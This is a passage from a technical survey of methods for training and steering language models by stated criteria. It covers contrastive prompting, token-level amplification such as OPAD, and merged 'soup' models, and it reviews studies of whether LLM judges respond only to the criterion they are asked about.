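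On 2,000 pairs with human labels, the finished RLCD preference models picked the human favorite for helpfulness 64.4% of the time with 7B data and 66.7% with 30B data. For harmlessness, the figures were only 52.4% and 55.9%. The RLAIF models scored 35.6% and 45.7% on harmlessness, below the 50% expected from guessing. A preference model can evidently improve the writing model even if it agrees with people on individual pairs only slightly more often than chance.

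### Asking for a three out of ten

Contrasting prompts can also vary how much two responses differ in quality. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked a model for "a top-notch response" that deserves 10 out of 10, and then for "a good response" that deserves a lower score, such as 3. They automatically labeled the first response as the better one and trained the model on the pairs with a variant of DPO. The improved model then wrote the pairs for the next round, and the process ran for three rounds.

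Xu and colleagues avoided a judge for much the same reason as Yang and colleagues. When they had Mistral-7B grade responses from 1 to 5, it gave about 80% of them a 4, so the grades did little to rank the responses. Their method steers by a single stated criterion, overall quality, which is very broad. The same wording could ask for 3 out of 10 on conciseness, though they did not test this.

The losing response's target score rose each round, from 3 to 5 and then to 9 according to the method description, or 7 according to the reported results. The idea is that a model soon learns to tell a 10 from a 3 and then needs pairs with closer scores. This conflicts with the reasoning behind *RLCD*, which makes the two responses more different so that fewer labels are wrong. Closer pairs have more wrong labels, and they help only if the model has become good enough at writing responses that match the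 requested score.

In this experiment they did help. Xu and colleagues measured success on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with a reference system's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. Mistral-7B's win rate was 21.5% after ordinary preference training and 25.9% after the three rounds. With the losing score fixed at 3, it reached 23.7%. A version that used the model as its own judge ended at 19.7%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to a smaller set of questions, the score was 6.0 both before and after the three rounds.

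GPT-4 judged general quality on these benchmarks without seeing the wording of the two prompts. This makes the test more independent than one in which the judge receives the steering criterion, but a criterion as broad as overall quality is largely the same as the one GPT-4 was applying.

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that asking for a higher score yields better responses on average. They start from Bayes' theorem, as above, with a score r in place of the criterion, and assume that the probability of a score peaks at the response's true quality. But this assumption holds only if the model already matches scores to the right quality, which is the main thing in doubt. As a check, they had a separate reward model score the responses. The average rose with the requested score, but it does not show what share of individual pairs have the wrong label.

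The high-scoring prompt was less useful without further training. Adding it at the time of writing raised the AlpacaEval result only from 21.5% to 22.5% and lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.0 to 5.5. The model had started adding remarks such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer", which GPT-4 marked down. Xu and colleagues filtered out such remarks before training.

### Amplifying a criterion token by token

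If a criterion in the prompt moves the response in the right direction but not far enough, software can exaggerate the movement while the model writes. At each step it computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with the criterion in the prompt and once without. Call them π_c(v) and π_0(v) for a candidate token v. The software then samples from

p(v) ∝ π_c(v) · (π_c(v) / π_0(v))^α

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. With α = 0 this is ordinary prompting. As α grows, tokens that the criterion made more probable gain further and the others lose.

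Suppose a model has answered the pancake question with "The pan is already hot" and can now end the sentence or go on. The criterion is conciseness, and for simplicity only three tokens are possible. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Full stop | Comma | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the criterion | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| With the criterion (α = 0) | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.405 | 0.155 |
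| α = 1 | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.116 |
| α = 2 | 0.703 | 0.239 | 0.058 |

The criterion alone makes the full stop more probable, but the comma is still more probable than the full stop. For α = 1, the full stop's weight is 0.35 · (0.35 / 0.20) = 0.6125, the comma's is 0.405, and the weight of "and" is 0.133. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the row in the table. A program that always takes the most probable token would now end the sentence.

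The ratio can also promote tokens that should stay rare. If the criterion raised the probability of an odd fourth token from 0.001 to 0.02, its weight at α = 1 would be 0.02 · 20 = 0.4, almost the same as the comma's. The formula increases a token's weight regardless of why the token became more probable. If the word "concise" also makes the model blunter, a larger α will amplify the bluntness too.

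The method needs the model's probabilities for every candidate token, so it suits models that run on the developer's own machines. It does not change the model, so the next request can use a different criterion or none.

### Linear Alignment and OPAD

Gao and colleagues derived their version, Linear Alignment, as a one-step approximation to RLHF training. It works on the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. In the simplest case of their derivation, the new logits are

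z = z_0 + λ · (z_c − z_0) / ‖z_c − z_0‖

where z_0 and z_c are the logits without and with the principle, ‖·‖ is the length of the difference, and λ is the step size. This is the formula above with 1 + α = λ / ‖z_c − z_0‖. The amplification therefore varies from token to token, and it is strongest where the principle made the least difference.

The general alignment test used the set of principles described at the start of this section. The GPT-4 judge had its own instructions about following the request and being helpful, and did not receive those principles. On Vicuna-7B, Linear Alignment won 41% of comparisons with the unprompted model and lost 19%, while the plain prompt won 31% and lost 16%. On Qwen-72B-Chat, Linear Alignment won 32% and lost 14%, while the plain prompt made almost no difference. Human evaluators gave similar results to GPT-4's on the 7B models.

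A second test covered individual preferences. Each of its 536 questions came with four user descriptions and an answer written for each user, and the model had to choose the answer that suited a given user. Linear Alignment raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66.1% to 77.2%. The choices were scored against an answer key, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they measure how well a model recognizes a suitable answer, not how well it writes one.

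The amplified principles also affected performance on unrelated tasks. Mistral's score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, fell from 51.1 to 41.7, but its scores on most of the other benchmarks changed little.

*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OPAD. It uses the ratio formula with α = 1/β, where β again limits how far the model moves, and adds the ratio for the previous token to the exponent. As printed, this addition has no effect, because the previous token is already fixed and contributes the same factor to every candidate. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that it raised OPAD's wins over plain prompting from 30.3% to 35.8% on one test, while losses rose from 22.3% to 23.5%. Their code presumably carries over the previous step's ratios for the whole vocabulary, which would change the result.

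They also tested a simpler rule, which adds the raw difference in probability: π_c + α · (π_c − π_0). In the pancake example, α = 1 gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. At α = 3, the value for "and" is −0.10, so the rule needs a way to handle negative values.

OPAD's tests include eight single criteria from the Personalized Soups study, among them concise, informative, sarcastic, unfriendly and understandable to an elementary school student. Another set had the model write as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet or a talk show host. These roles combine several qualities, but Zhu and colleagues give more detailed numbers for them. On Vicuna-7B, OPAD won 56.0% of comparisons against plain prompting with the same role and lost 7.5%. On Vicuna-33B, it won 39.5% and lost 12.5%. They conclude that amplification helps most when a model has the knowledge it needs but follows instructions imperfectly.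 The benefit was smaller but still substantial on Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model with RLHF training, where OPAD won 35.0% and lost 15.0%.

More amplification was not always better. With β = 2 (α = 0.5), OPAD won 55.5% of the role comparisons and lost 7.3%. Lowering β strengthens the amplification. At β = 1 OPAD won slightly more but lost 18.8%, and at β = 0.5 it lost more often than it won. Zhu and colleagues warn that strict adherence can make responses formulaic or rigid. OPAD also took about twice as long to produce each token. Gao and colleagues had avoided most of that delay by running both computations in parallel.

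In all of OPAD's tests, the judge received a slightly reworded version of the steering criterion. For the eight single criteria, it had to pick the response that "addresses the request well" and also fits the criterion better, so it is unclear which requirement decided a win. The judge was also instructed not to let length influence its verdict, which is sensible when the criterion is sarcasm but conflicts with the criterion when it is conciseness.

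On Vicuna-7B, OPAD won 35.5% of the role comparisons with Linear Alignment and lost 19.5%. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where it won 20.0% and lost 17.5%. *Amulet* (2025), which also adapts a model to a user's preferences while the model writes, compared its method with Linear Alignment and with a plain preference prompt on four criteria: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting.

All these methods need someone to state the criterion. *Drift* (2025) starts from a few examples of what a user prefers and estimates how much weight the user gives to each of several attributes. It then applies the weighted combination during decoding, without retraining the model. In the notation used here, a combination of criteria with weights w₁, w₂ and so on could take the form

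p(v) ∝ π_0(v) · (π_1(v) / π_0(v))^w₁ · (π_2(v) / π_0(v))^w₂ · …

where π_1 and π_2 are the probabilities with the first and second criterion in the prompt. With a single criterion and a weight of 1 + α, this is the earlier formula again. A negative weight steers away from a quality, so a user who likes short answers but dislikes jokes could have a positive weight on conciseness and a negative one on humor.

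## Using one criterion to write, label and evaluate

A developer can use the same criterion at every stage of training. Jang and colleagues did so in the 2023 study that also supplied OPAD's eight test criteria. They used one sentence to steer the model that wrote the training responses, instruct GPT-4 when it judged those responses, specify which quality the reward model scored, and have GPT-4 compare the finished models.

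The main experiments used six criteria in three opposed pairs. Each criterion begins "Generate a response that" for the writer and "Choose a response that" for the judge, apart from small changes in grammar.

| Pair | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "can be easily understood by an elementary school student" | "only a PhD Student in that specific field could understand" |
| Informativeness | "is concise and to the point, without being verbose" | "is very informative, without missing any background information" |
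| Style | "is friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend" | "in an unfriendly manner" |

Some of these are less simple than they look. The friendly version also includes humor, though an unfriendly answer can be funny. The PhD version is literally a request for text that most people can't understand, which is different from a request for expert knowledge.

### From one prompt to four comparisons

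The training prompts were 10,000 instructions from a public collection called GPT4-Alpaca. If the pancake question were one of them and the criterion were conciseness, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Tulu-30B, an open model trained to follow instructions, receives the question with the "Generate" sentence and writes two responses. Both count as positive.
2. GPT-4 receives the question, the two responses and the "Choose" sentence, and picks one.
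3. The program adds a neutral response and a negative one, presumably written without the criterion and for its opposite.
4. The reward model trains on four comparisons: GPT-4's choice over the other positive response, a positive over the neutral, a positive over the negative, and the neutral over the negative. When only one positive response takes part, the program picks it at random.

If each comparison enters the Bradley-Terry formula separately, training on this prompt minimizes

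−log σ(r₁ − r₂) − log σ(r₊ − r₀) − log σ(r₊ − r₋) − log σ(r₀ − r₋)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the chosen and rejected positive responses, r₊ is the score of a randomly chosen positive, and r₀ and r₋ are the scores of the neutral and negative responses. Only the first term needs a judge. The other three take their labels from the prompts, as contrastive generation does.

Jang and colleagues added the extra responses because a reward model trained on only the two positive ones was less robust during reinforcement learning. They then trained Tulu-7B, so the reward model scored text from a different model than the one that generated its training data.

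### Two ways to combine criteria

A user who wants an answer that is simple, concise and friendly has three criteria at once. Taking one version from each pair gives eight such combinations. In general, the goal is a model that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards,

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

with weights that change from user to user. Here the weights are effectively on or off, depending on whether the user chose the criterion.

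Prompted-MORL, short for prompted multi-objective reinforcement learning, trains one model on all the combinations. The prompt contains the request x and three criteria c₁, c₂ and c₃. After the model writes a response y, the reward model scores it three times, with one criterion in its prompt each time, and training uses the average:

R = [r(x, c₁, y) + r(x, c₂, y) + r(x, c₃, y)] / 3

Jang and colleagues found that a single reward model given the criterion as input worked better in their experiments than a separate reward model for each criterion. They suspect that scores from separate models are hard to put on a common scale.

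The other method, which gave the study its name, trains a separate copy of Tulu-7B for each criterion and combines the copies only when a user asks. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the combined model takes a weighted average of them:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

All the copies start from the same parameters θ₀. Writing Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the changes that training made, equal weights give

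θ = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) / 3

The merged model therefore gets only a third of the change from each criterion's training, and a criterion's effect can weaken if the other two changes don't reinforce it. Sample answers about whether a banana is a fruit or a herb suggest this happens. The merged model for a simple, concise, sarcastic answer wrote 54 words, while the one for a simple, informative, sarcastic answer wrote 23. The simple, informative, unfriendly answer ended with a cheerful offer of further help. These are single examples, so they can't show how often this happens.

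Averaging requires much less training when there are many criteria. With n opposed pairs, Prompted-MORL has to cover 2ⁿ combinations, while the soup needs 2n separately trained models. For ten pairs, that is 1,024 combinations against 20 models. Jang and colleagues tested this by adding "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the style criteria, which doubled the combinations to 16. They retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16 but trained only two new models for the soup. GPT-4 preferred the soup in 59.06% of the comparisons that had a winner.

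### What GPT-4 and people preferred

The evaluation paired each of 50 open-ended prompts from the Koala set with all eight combinations. GPT-4 compared two methods' responses on one criterion at a time and could declare a tie. GPT-4's prompt included three solved examples: a tie between responses that both lacked the quality, a clear win, and a win between two good responses. A win counted 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the sum over the three criteria decided the comparison. A response that won narrowly on conciseness and friendliness but failed badly on simplicity would still win overall. The final win rate excluded ties. Twenty-four crowdworkers also compared responses.

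The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five. The multitask model is Tulu-7B trained to imitate the responses GPT-4 chose.

| Method | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, no criteria | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Criteria in the prompt only | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Multitask model | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Soup (averaged parameters) | 55.23% | 55.29% |

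Jang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can combine several criteria only to a limited extent. Human judgments support this more strongly than GPT-4's, which gave prompting a win rate slightly above 50%. The evaluation favored the trained methods in one respect, because during training the researchers kept the version of each model with the highest average reward on the same 50 prompts they later used for evaluation.

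GPT-4 and people ranked the two main methods in opposite order, but the evidence that they really disagree is weak. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the soup 174 to 154, and people preferred Prompted-MORL 86 to 67. Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-4's more than a quarter of the time, and one at least as uneven as people's about one time in seven. The human results also include inconsistent win rates for ordinary RLHF over plain prompting, with 52.7% in the main results, 45.6% in the appendix total and 63.3% from adding up the eight combinations listed in the appendix. The human average for prompting could therefore be off by a few percentage points.

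Appendix B of the study breaks the win rates down by criterion, but in an indirect way. The figure for "elementary" is the average over the four combinations that include it, and each combination's result already mixes three criteria. The same rule, applied to the appendix's counts for the soup against Prompted-MORL, gives these win rates for the soup:

| Criterion | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
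| Elementary | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| PhD student | 55.1% | 37.5% |
| Concise | 55.8% | 44.7% |
| Informative | 51.2% | 37.6% |
| Friendly | 52.5% | 44.6% |
| Unfriendly | 54.4% | 37.7% |

The reversal appears in all six rows, but the rows aren't independent confirmations because they reuse the same eight results. The friendlier of two responses can also raise the "unfriendly" figure by winning on simplicity and conciseness. A reader would need GPT-4's verdicts on a single criterion, not the summed scores, to learn how well a method delivers that quality.

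In a separate comparison of general helpfulness, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response it preferred overall. Ordinary RLHF came first. The multitask model, Prompted-MORL and the soup scored close to the original Tulu-7B, and plain prompting did much worse. A low score isn't necessarily a failure, because six of the eight combinations ask for an unfriendly answer, one that only a PhD student could follow, or both, and a model that obeys such a prompt should lose on general preference. But obedience can't fully explain the low score for prompting, since GPT-4 also judged that it followed the criteria less well than the soup did.

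### What later studies found with the same material

*Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reused the six criteria, the reward training data, the 50 evaluation prompts, Tulu-7B and the scoring rule, but plain prompting looked far stronger. In the original GPT-4 evaluation, putting the criteria in the prompt beat giving no criteria in 54.05% of comparisons. In the later study it did so in 81.57%, and the soup beat prompting in only 51.34%. Differences in how the responses were sampled or in the version of GPT-4 could have contributed, but neither study tests this.

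In the same experiments, a model trained on all combinations beat the soup in 54.02% of comparisons. That model was close to Prompted-MORL, so a later evaluation by GPT-4 agreed with the original study's crowdworkers.

Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging parameters can wash out a quality such as humor because the weights stay the same throughout a response. Their alternative mixes the separately trained models' probabilities for each next token:

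p(v) = α₁p₁(v) + α₂p₂(v) + α₃p₃(v)

A small control model chooses the weights α for every token. With equal, fixed weights, this mixture had an average win rate of 56.45%, barely above the soup's 55.90%, which suggests that mixing outputs instead of parameters makes little difference by itself. Trained weights raised the average to 62.00%, which supports adjusting the weights as the text develops. The control model narrowly lost to the model trained on all combinations in a direct comparison.

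*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treated the six criteria as six users. Its model received only a user's identity, not the wording of the criterion, and had to learn from the labels what that user liked. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of Tulu-7B, which had the criterion in its prompt, and preferred them in 70.24% of comparisons on average. The rate was 90.48% for the user who liked concise answers but only 48.00% for the one who liked informative answers. These results suggest that a model can learn much of a criterion from the labels alone.

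These results also support the higher estimate of how much prompting helps. The same trained model won 88.93% of the time against Tulu-7B prompted without the criterion. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two averages imply that Tulu-7B with the criterion would beat Tulu-7B without it about 77% of the time. This estimate is rough because it averages over six criteria, but it is much closer to 81.57% than to 54.05%.

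The data are a limited stand-in for real users. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted how often the simulated users disagreed. At least one of the six differed from the others on every pair, and at least three in ten differed from the majority on 98% of pairs. In a collection of summaries labeled by real annotators, the figures were 49% and 27%. Dong and colleagues attribute the near-total disagreement to the opposed criteria. The simulated users are also built to be perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Such data make it easier to show that a method can tell users apart, but they don't show how much real users would gain.

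Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' labels. It became much better at predicting those users' choices, but its safety and reasoning results on RewardBench fell substantially. Across the datasets they studied, the losses reached 20%.

### When both responses already fit the criterion

Using a criterion to write both responses can make the judge's label a less reliable measure of that criterion. If Tulu-30B follows an instruction to be concise well, both answers will be concise, and GPT-4 may choose between them based on some other difference. None of these studies tests this directly.

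As an invented example, suppose the log-odds that a judge picks response A over response B are 2c + 0.5q, where c is how much more concise A is and q is how much more accurate. If A is short and careless and B is long and accurate, with c = 1 and q = −1, the log-odds are 1.5 and the judge picks A 82% of the time. If both are short, with c = 0.1 and q = −1, the log-odds are −0.3 and the judge picks A only 43% of the time, although A is still more concise. The judge is equally sensitive to conciseness in both cases, but the responses in the second pair differ much less in conciseness.

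The wording may add to the problem. Both answers can meet the condition in "Choose a response that is concise", whereas "Which response is more concise?" requires comparing them. A forced choice also rules out a tie. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), which follows this labeling method, tells GPT-4 to choose randomly when two outputs are equal. But a language model asked to choose at random may follow its usual preference for a position or a style.

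The neutral and negative responses partly address this problem because they differ from the positive ones much more clearly than the two positive ones differ from each other. The reward model therefore learns about the criterion from three of the four comparisons, even if it learns nothing about it from GPT-4's verdict. Jang and colleagues found that training on two positive responses alone was less robust, which fits this explanation, but they did not examine the cause.

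However, the extra comparisons lose influence as the reward model learns. In Bradley-Terry training, a comparison's pull on the scores is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Suppose the reward model already scores the positive responses 3 points above the negative one, with the neutral response halfway between. The three extra comparisons then have pulls of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.05, for a total of 0.41. A comparison between two positive responses with equal scores still has a pull of 0.50. If GPT-4's choices between them consistently favor, say, confident answers, the reward model can keep learning to reward confidence. Jang and colleagues went through the training data only once, which leaves less time for this to happen.

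Negative responses also introduce confounders, because they can differ from the positive ones in anything the steering prompt changes. *BAPO* (2024) notes that response lengths vary between the preferences in this dataset. A reward model for friendliness could therefore learn partly from length. Filtering out confounded pairs can reduce this problem, but adding more negatives of the same kind would repeat it.

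It is hard to tell how many of the released pairs have two responses that fit the criterion equally well, because later papers describe the pairs differently. Dong and colleagues report that the responses came from prompts with different combinations of preferences, and Li and colleagues report that Tulu-7B generated them. The labels are at least far from random, because the model that learned from hidden criteria succeeded.

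### When the writer and the evaluator share the wording

Another risk of reusing a criterion for evaluation is that the writer and the evaluator may misread it in the same way, so the evaluation counts the mistake as a success. This could happen with the PhD criterion. One of the soup's answers to the banana question, written to be expert, informative and unfriendly, is a confusing string of classification terms that ends by denying that a banana is a fruit. Hardly anyone could understand it, so an evaluator that takes the criterion literally might prefer it to a clear expert answer.

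The results give this argument mixed support. Plain prompting did better when GPT-4 judged the responses than when people did, as one would expect if GPT-4 accepted superficial signs of a quality that people did not. But Prompted-MORL learned from GPT-4's labels, and people favored it more than GPT-4 did. The hidden-criteria experiment can't settle the question either, because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and evaluated the result using the same criteria. A direct test would evaluate the same responses differently, for example with a reworded criterion, a readability formula or questions that check what a reader understood.

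### Whether models write and judge by the same qualities

The shared-misreading argument assumes that a model understands a criterion similarly when it writes and when it judges. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that models can behave very differently in the two roles. The study looked at overall quality rather than single narrow criteria, so its results bear on the assumption only indirectly.

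To find out what a model aims for when writing, Oh and colleagues asked it for five responses that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, much as Xu and colleagues had asked for scores out of 10. They treated the response with the higher target score as the one the model preferred. To find out what it values when judging, they had it choose between two existing responses. For each quality, such as length or the number of facts, they then calculated

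score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

where C counts the pairs in which the preferred response has more of the quality, D the pairs in which it has less, and T the ties. A score of 1 means that the preferred response always has more.

For summaries of Reddit posts, length scored 0.978 in GPT-4o's writing. If no two summaries had the same length, the one with the higher target score was longer in about 99% of pairs. People cared most about whether a summary kept the post's intent (0.596) and matched its formality (0.594). The researchers then ranked the qualities by score and compared each model's ranking with people's, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

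| Model | Writing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.156 | 0.822 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.289 | 0.778 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.111 | 0.733 |
| Tulu 2.5, trained with a 70B reward model | 0.111 | 0.644 |
| Tulu 2.5, trained with a 13B reward model | −0.156 | 0.511 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.200 | 0.244 |

The values are consistent with a ranking of ten qualities, which form 45 pairs. GPT-4o's ranking matched people's on 41 of those pairs when it judged, but on only 26 when it wrote. With so few qualities, the differences between models in the writing column mean little, but the gap between writing and judging is large for every model except Mixtral.

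Part of the gap may come from the method. A model that has to produce five levels of quality can easily make them differ by adding detail. The judging test used other texts, in which length may have varied less. Oh and colleagues checked that the responses with a target score of 5 were the closest to what the models write without any score, but this doesn't show that length affects their ordinary writing so strongly. The longer summaries weren't usually worse. In a small human evaluation with 90 pairs per model, people preferred the GPT-4o summary with the higher target score 72.2% of the time.

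The reward models used to train the two Tulu models came closer to people's ranking of the qualities than the trained models did in either role. This suggests that the writing model can learn something else even when the labels and reward model capture the right qualities.

Oh and colleagues also used the better judging to improve the writing. For each of 100 posts, a model wrote two summaries, GPT-4o chose one and explained why, and the model wrote a new version. When GPT-4o was also the writer, the agreement between its changes and people's ranking of the qualities was 0.45, compared with −0.07 and −0.29 for two kinds of rewriting without feedback. With GPT-4o's feedback, agreement was also positive for LLaMA (0.20) and Tulu (0.16).

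## Whether a judge responds only to the named criterion

The invented judge in the last section picked response A over response B with log-odds of 2c + 0.5q, where c is how much more concise A is and q is how much more accurate it is. If the prompt asks only about conciseness, the weight on accuracy should be zero. Nobody can look up these weights in a real judge, so researchers test for them indirectly.

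In a perturbation test, researchers edit a text to change one quality and check which verdicts change. For example, they might add a factual error to one of two identical answers without changing its length. The two answers are still equally concise, but the invented judge would pick the accurate one as "more concise" 62% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from guessing. This is direct evidence about causes, because the researchers know what they changed. However, the test depends on edits that change only the intended quality, and cutting a paragraph from the long pancake answer changes its length, depth and organization at once. Someone also has to decide which criteria an edit ought to affect.

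Another test uses pairs of responses where people prefer one response on one criterion and the other on a different criterion. A judge that ignores the criterion and always picks its overall favorite will get one of the two questions wrong. The test can use ordinary responses, which makes it closer to real labeling work. But it can miss a small influence from other qualities, because a large difference in the named quality can outweigh it. A judge that fails may also simply understand the criterion poorly.

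Researchers can also have a judge rate many texts on several qualities, subtract from each rating the score that the text's overall quality predicts, and check whether the remainders for different qualities are still correlated. This method doesn't require editing the texts, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers estimate overall quality.

### Eleven criteria and eighteen edits

An early study raised the suspicion that judges mix up criteria. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 rate the summaries in SummEval on fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. (NLG stands for natural language generation.) Its scores for one quality sometimes agreed better with people's ratings of a different quality than with their ratings of the same one. Its scores for the four qualities were also more alike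 than the human experts' were, and some of its written explanations discussed qualities the prompt didn't ask about.

To find out what affected the scores, Hu and colleagues arranged 11 criteria in a tree. Overall quality, at the top, divides into readability and adequacy. Readability covers fluency, coherence and simplicity, and fluency in turn covers grammaticality. Adequacy covers informativeness and faithfulness, and faithfulness covers not contradicting the source and not adding claims it doesn't support. These criteria overlap by definition, so a spelling mistake should lower the scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not the other seven.

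They designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one criterion, and had GPT-4 apply them to 1,000 texts: summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. Forty annotators checked a sample to see which criteria each edit affected. With the most detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts on each criterion. The table gives the average fall in score for six of the edits, with each edit's target criterion in brackets. One version of the criteria spells out a scale from 1 to 5, so a fall of 3.68 is close to the maximum of 4.

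| Edit (target) | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | Informativeness | No contradiction | No unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes (grammar) | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Conflicting fact (no contradiction) | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.52 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Added detail (no unsupported claims) | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.23 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Uncommon phrases (simplicity) | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
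| Sentences reordered (coherence) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Sentence deleted (informativeness) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Edits that introduced conflicting facts caused the most confusion between criteria. In one summary, Brian tells his friend Josh that other tablet brands are better than Apple. In the edited version, he calls Apple the best brand. The new sentence is grammatical, but edits like this lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points on average, three quarters of their effect on the criterion they targeted. The large drop in the last column is easier to justify, because a claim that contradicts the source is also unsupported by it.

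Spelling mistakes affected unrelated scores less, changing coherence scores about a third as much as grammar scores. Uncommon phrases barely affected unrelated scores. Added detail mostly lowered the scores one would expect, including simplicity, since it makes the text longer. GPT-3.5 could therefore separate some qualities but not others, and a single figure for how well a judge isolates criteria would not show this.

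The last two rows show the opposite failure. Putting a summary's sentences in the wrong order hardly changed its coherence score, and deleting a sentence hardly changed its informativeness score, although the annotators agreed that these edits should matter. A test that checked only whether scores stayed the same would have counted these results in GPT-3.5's favor.

Clearer prompts helped little. Hu and colleagues tried five versions of each criterion, from the bare term to a detailed description, and the scores were much the same, though the bare terms made scores for different criteria more alike. Telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion, list the relevant problems first, or check its own evaluation afterwards brought slight, unstable improvements. When they removed the criterion, contradictions and bad grammar still lowered the scores. They conclude that GPT-3.5 had a default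 way of evaluating text that persisted whatever criterion it was given.

GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the data, responded better to edits that should have mattered, but it was even more sensitive to edits that should not have. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, barely distinguished between criteria.

These judges scored one text at a time. A judge that sees both versions side by side might more easily notice that they are equally grammatical. The edits were also blatant, with several spelling mistakes in a three-sentence summary. Two ordinary responses usually differ less in any one quality but differ in many more qualities.

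### Stable verdicts that miss the change

Later work has separated the two failures more formally. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two probabilities:

S = the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged

R = the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict

S measures invariance, and R, which the paper calls construct sensitivity, measures responsiveness. The paper points out that a judge's score on one doesn't limit its score on the other, so years of research on judges' invariance to length, order and formatting give no information about R. Across seven judges and four domains, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319.

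Chen and colleagues asked judges to apply one fixed criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, so the judges never had to tell it apart from a second one. Their numbers therefore measure how well a judge detects changes in the quality it is grading. Unlike the work of Hu and colleagues, their study does not test whether judges confuse one criterion with another.

The edits that should change the verdict were of two kinds. Scope edits broaden a claim, for example by changing a result about one river basin to one about all basins. Strength edits make a claim more definite without broadening it, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". One model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then decided whether the edited sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence was the original.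 The human check helps prevent a judge from scoring well just because it makes the same errors as another model. 246 scope and strength edits and 96 control edits passed.

S is high partly because of the study's design. Each judge gave a grade, which the researchers converted into a verdict using a cutoff. Choosing a cutoff that few edits move the grade across raises S and lowers R, and the researchers compared the judges at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90. The low R at those cutoffs is more informative. Verdicts changed after 32% of the edits that should have changed them and 5.5% of the edits that should not have.

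R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges came from their vendors' smaller or cheaper lines, so the average may understate what the best current models can do. Every judge responded more to scope (0.383 on average) than to strength (0.262). Removing a hedge such as "may", which leaves a fluent, confident sentence with no sign that anything is missing, was the hardest change to detect, at 0.210.

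S also covers fewer kinds of edits than its name suggests, because the remaining control edits changed only formatting, formality and word order. Two kinds that made sentences longer were excluded because the annotators could not agree on whether they preserved the claim. An S of 0.945 is therefore not evidence that the judges ignored length, which is the most important confounder in many preference datasets.

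A judge might lower its grade after an edit without crossing the cutoff. Directly comparing the two sentences would avoid this problem, and the study includes a similar comparison. The model that checked the edits labeled the new sentence as claiming more than the old one for 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits. This was only one model, and no human had confirmed the direction of the edits, but the result gives little reason to expect that judges would detect such edits reliably if shown both sentences.

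### When two criteria favor different responses

Pairs of responses can test whether a judge applies the named criterion when another criterion favors the other response. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about images, has 425 prompts with two responses each. Nine doctoral students compared the responses on one criterion at a time, with three students assigned to each pair. Five criteria, including completeness, expressiveness and freedom from hallucination, apply to open-ended answers. Another five, including logic, exploration of alternatives and efficiency, apply to reasoning problems. On 315 of the prompts, at least two criteria favor different responses.

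All 25 judges also received one criterion per request, so any confusion arose without other criteria in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues scored them in three ways besides ordinary accuracy:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right.
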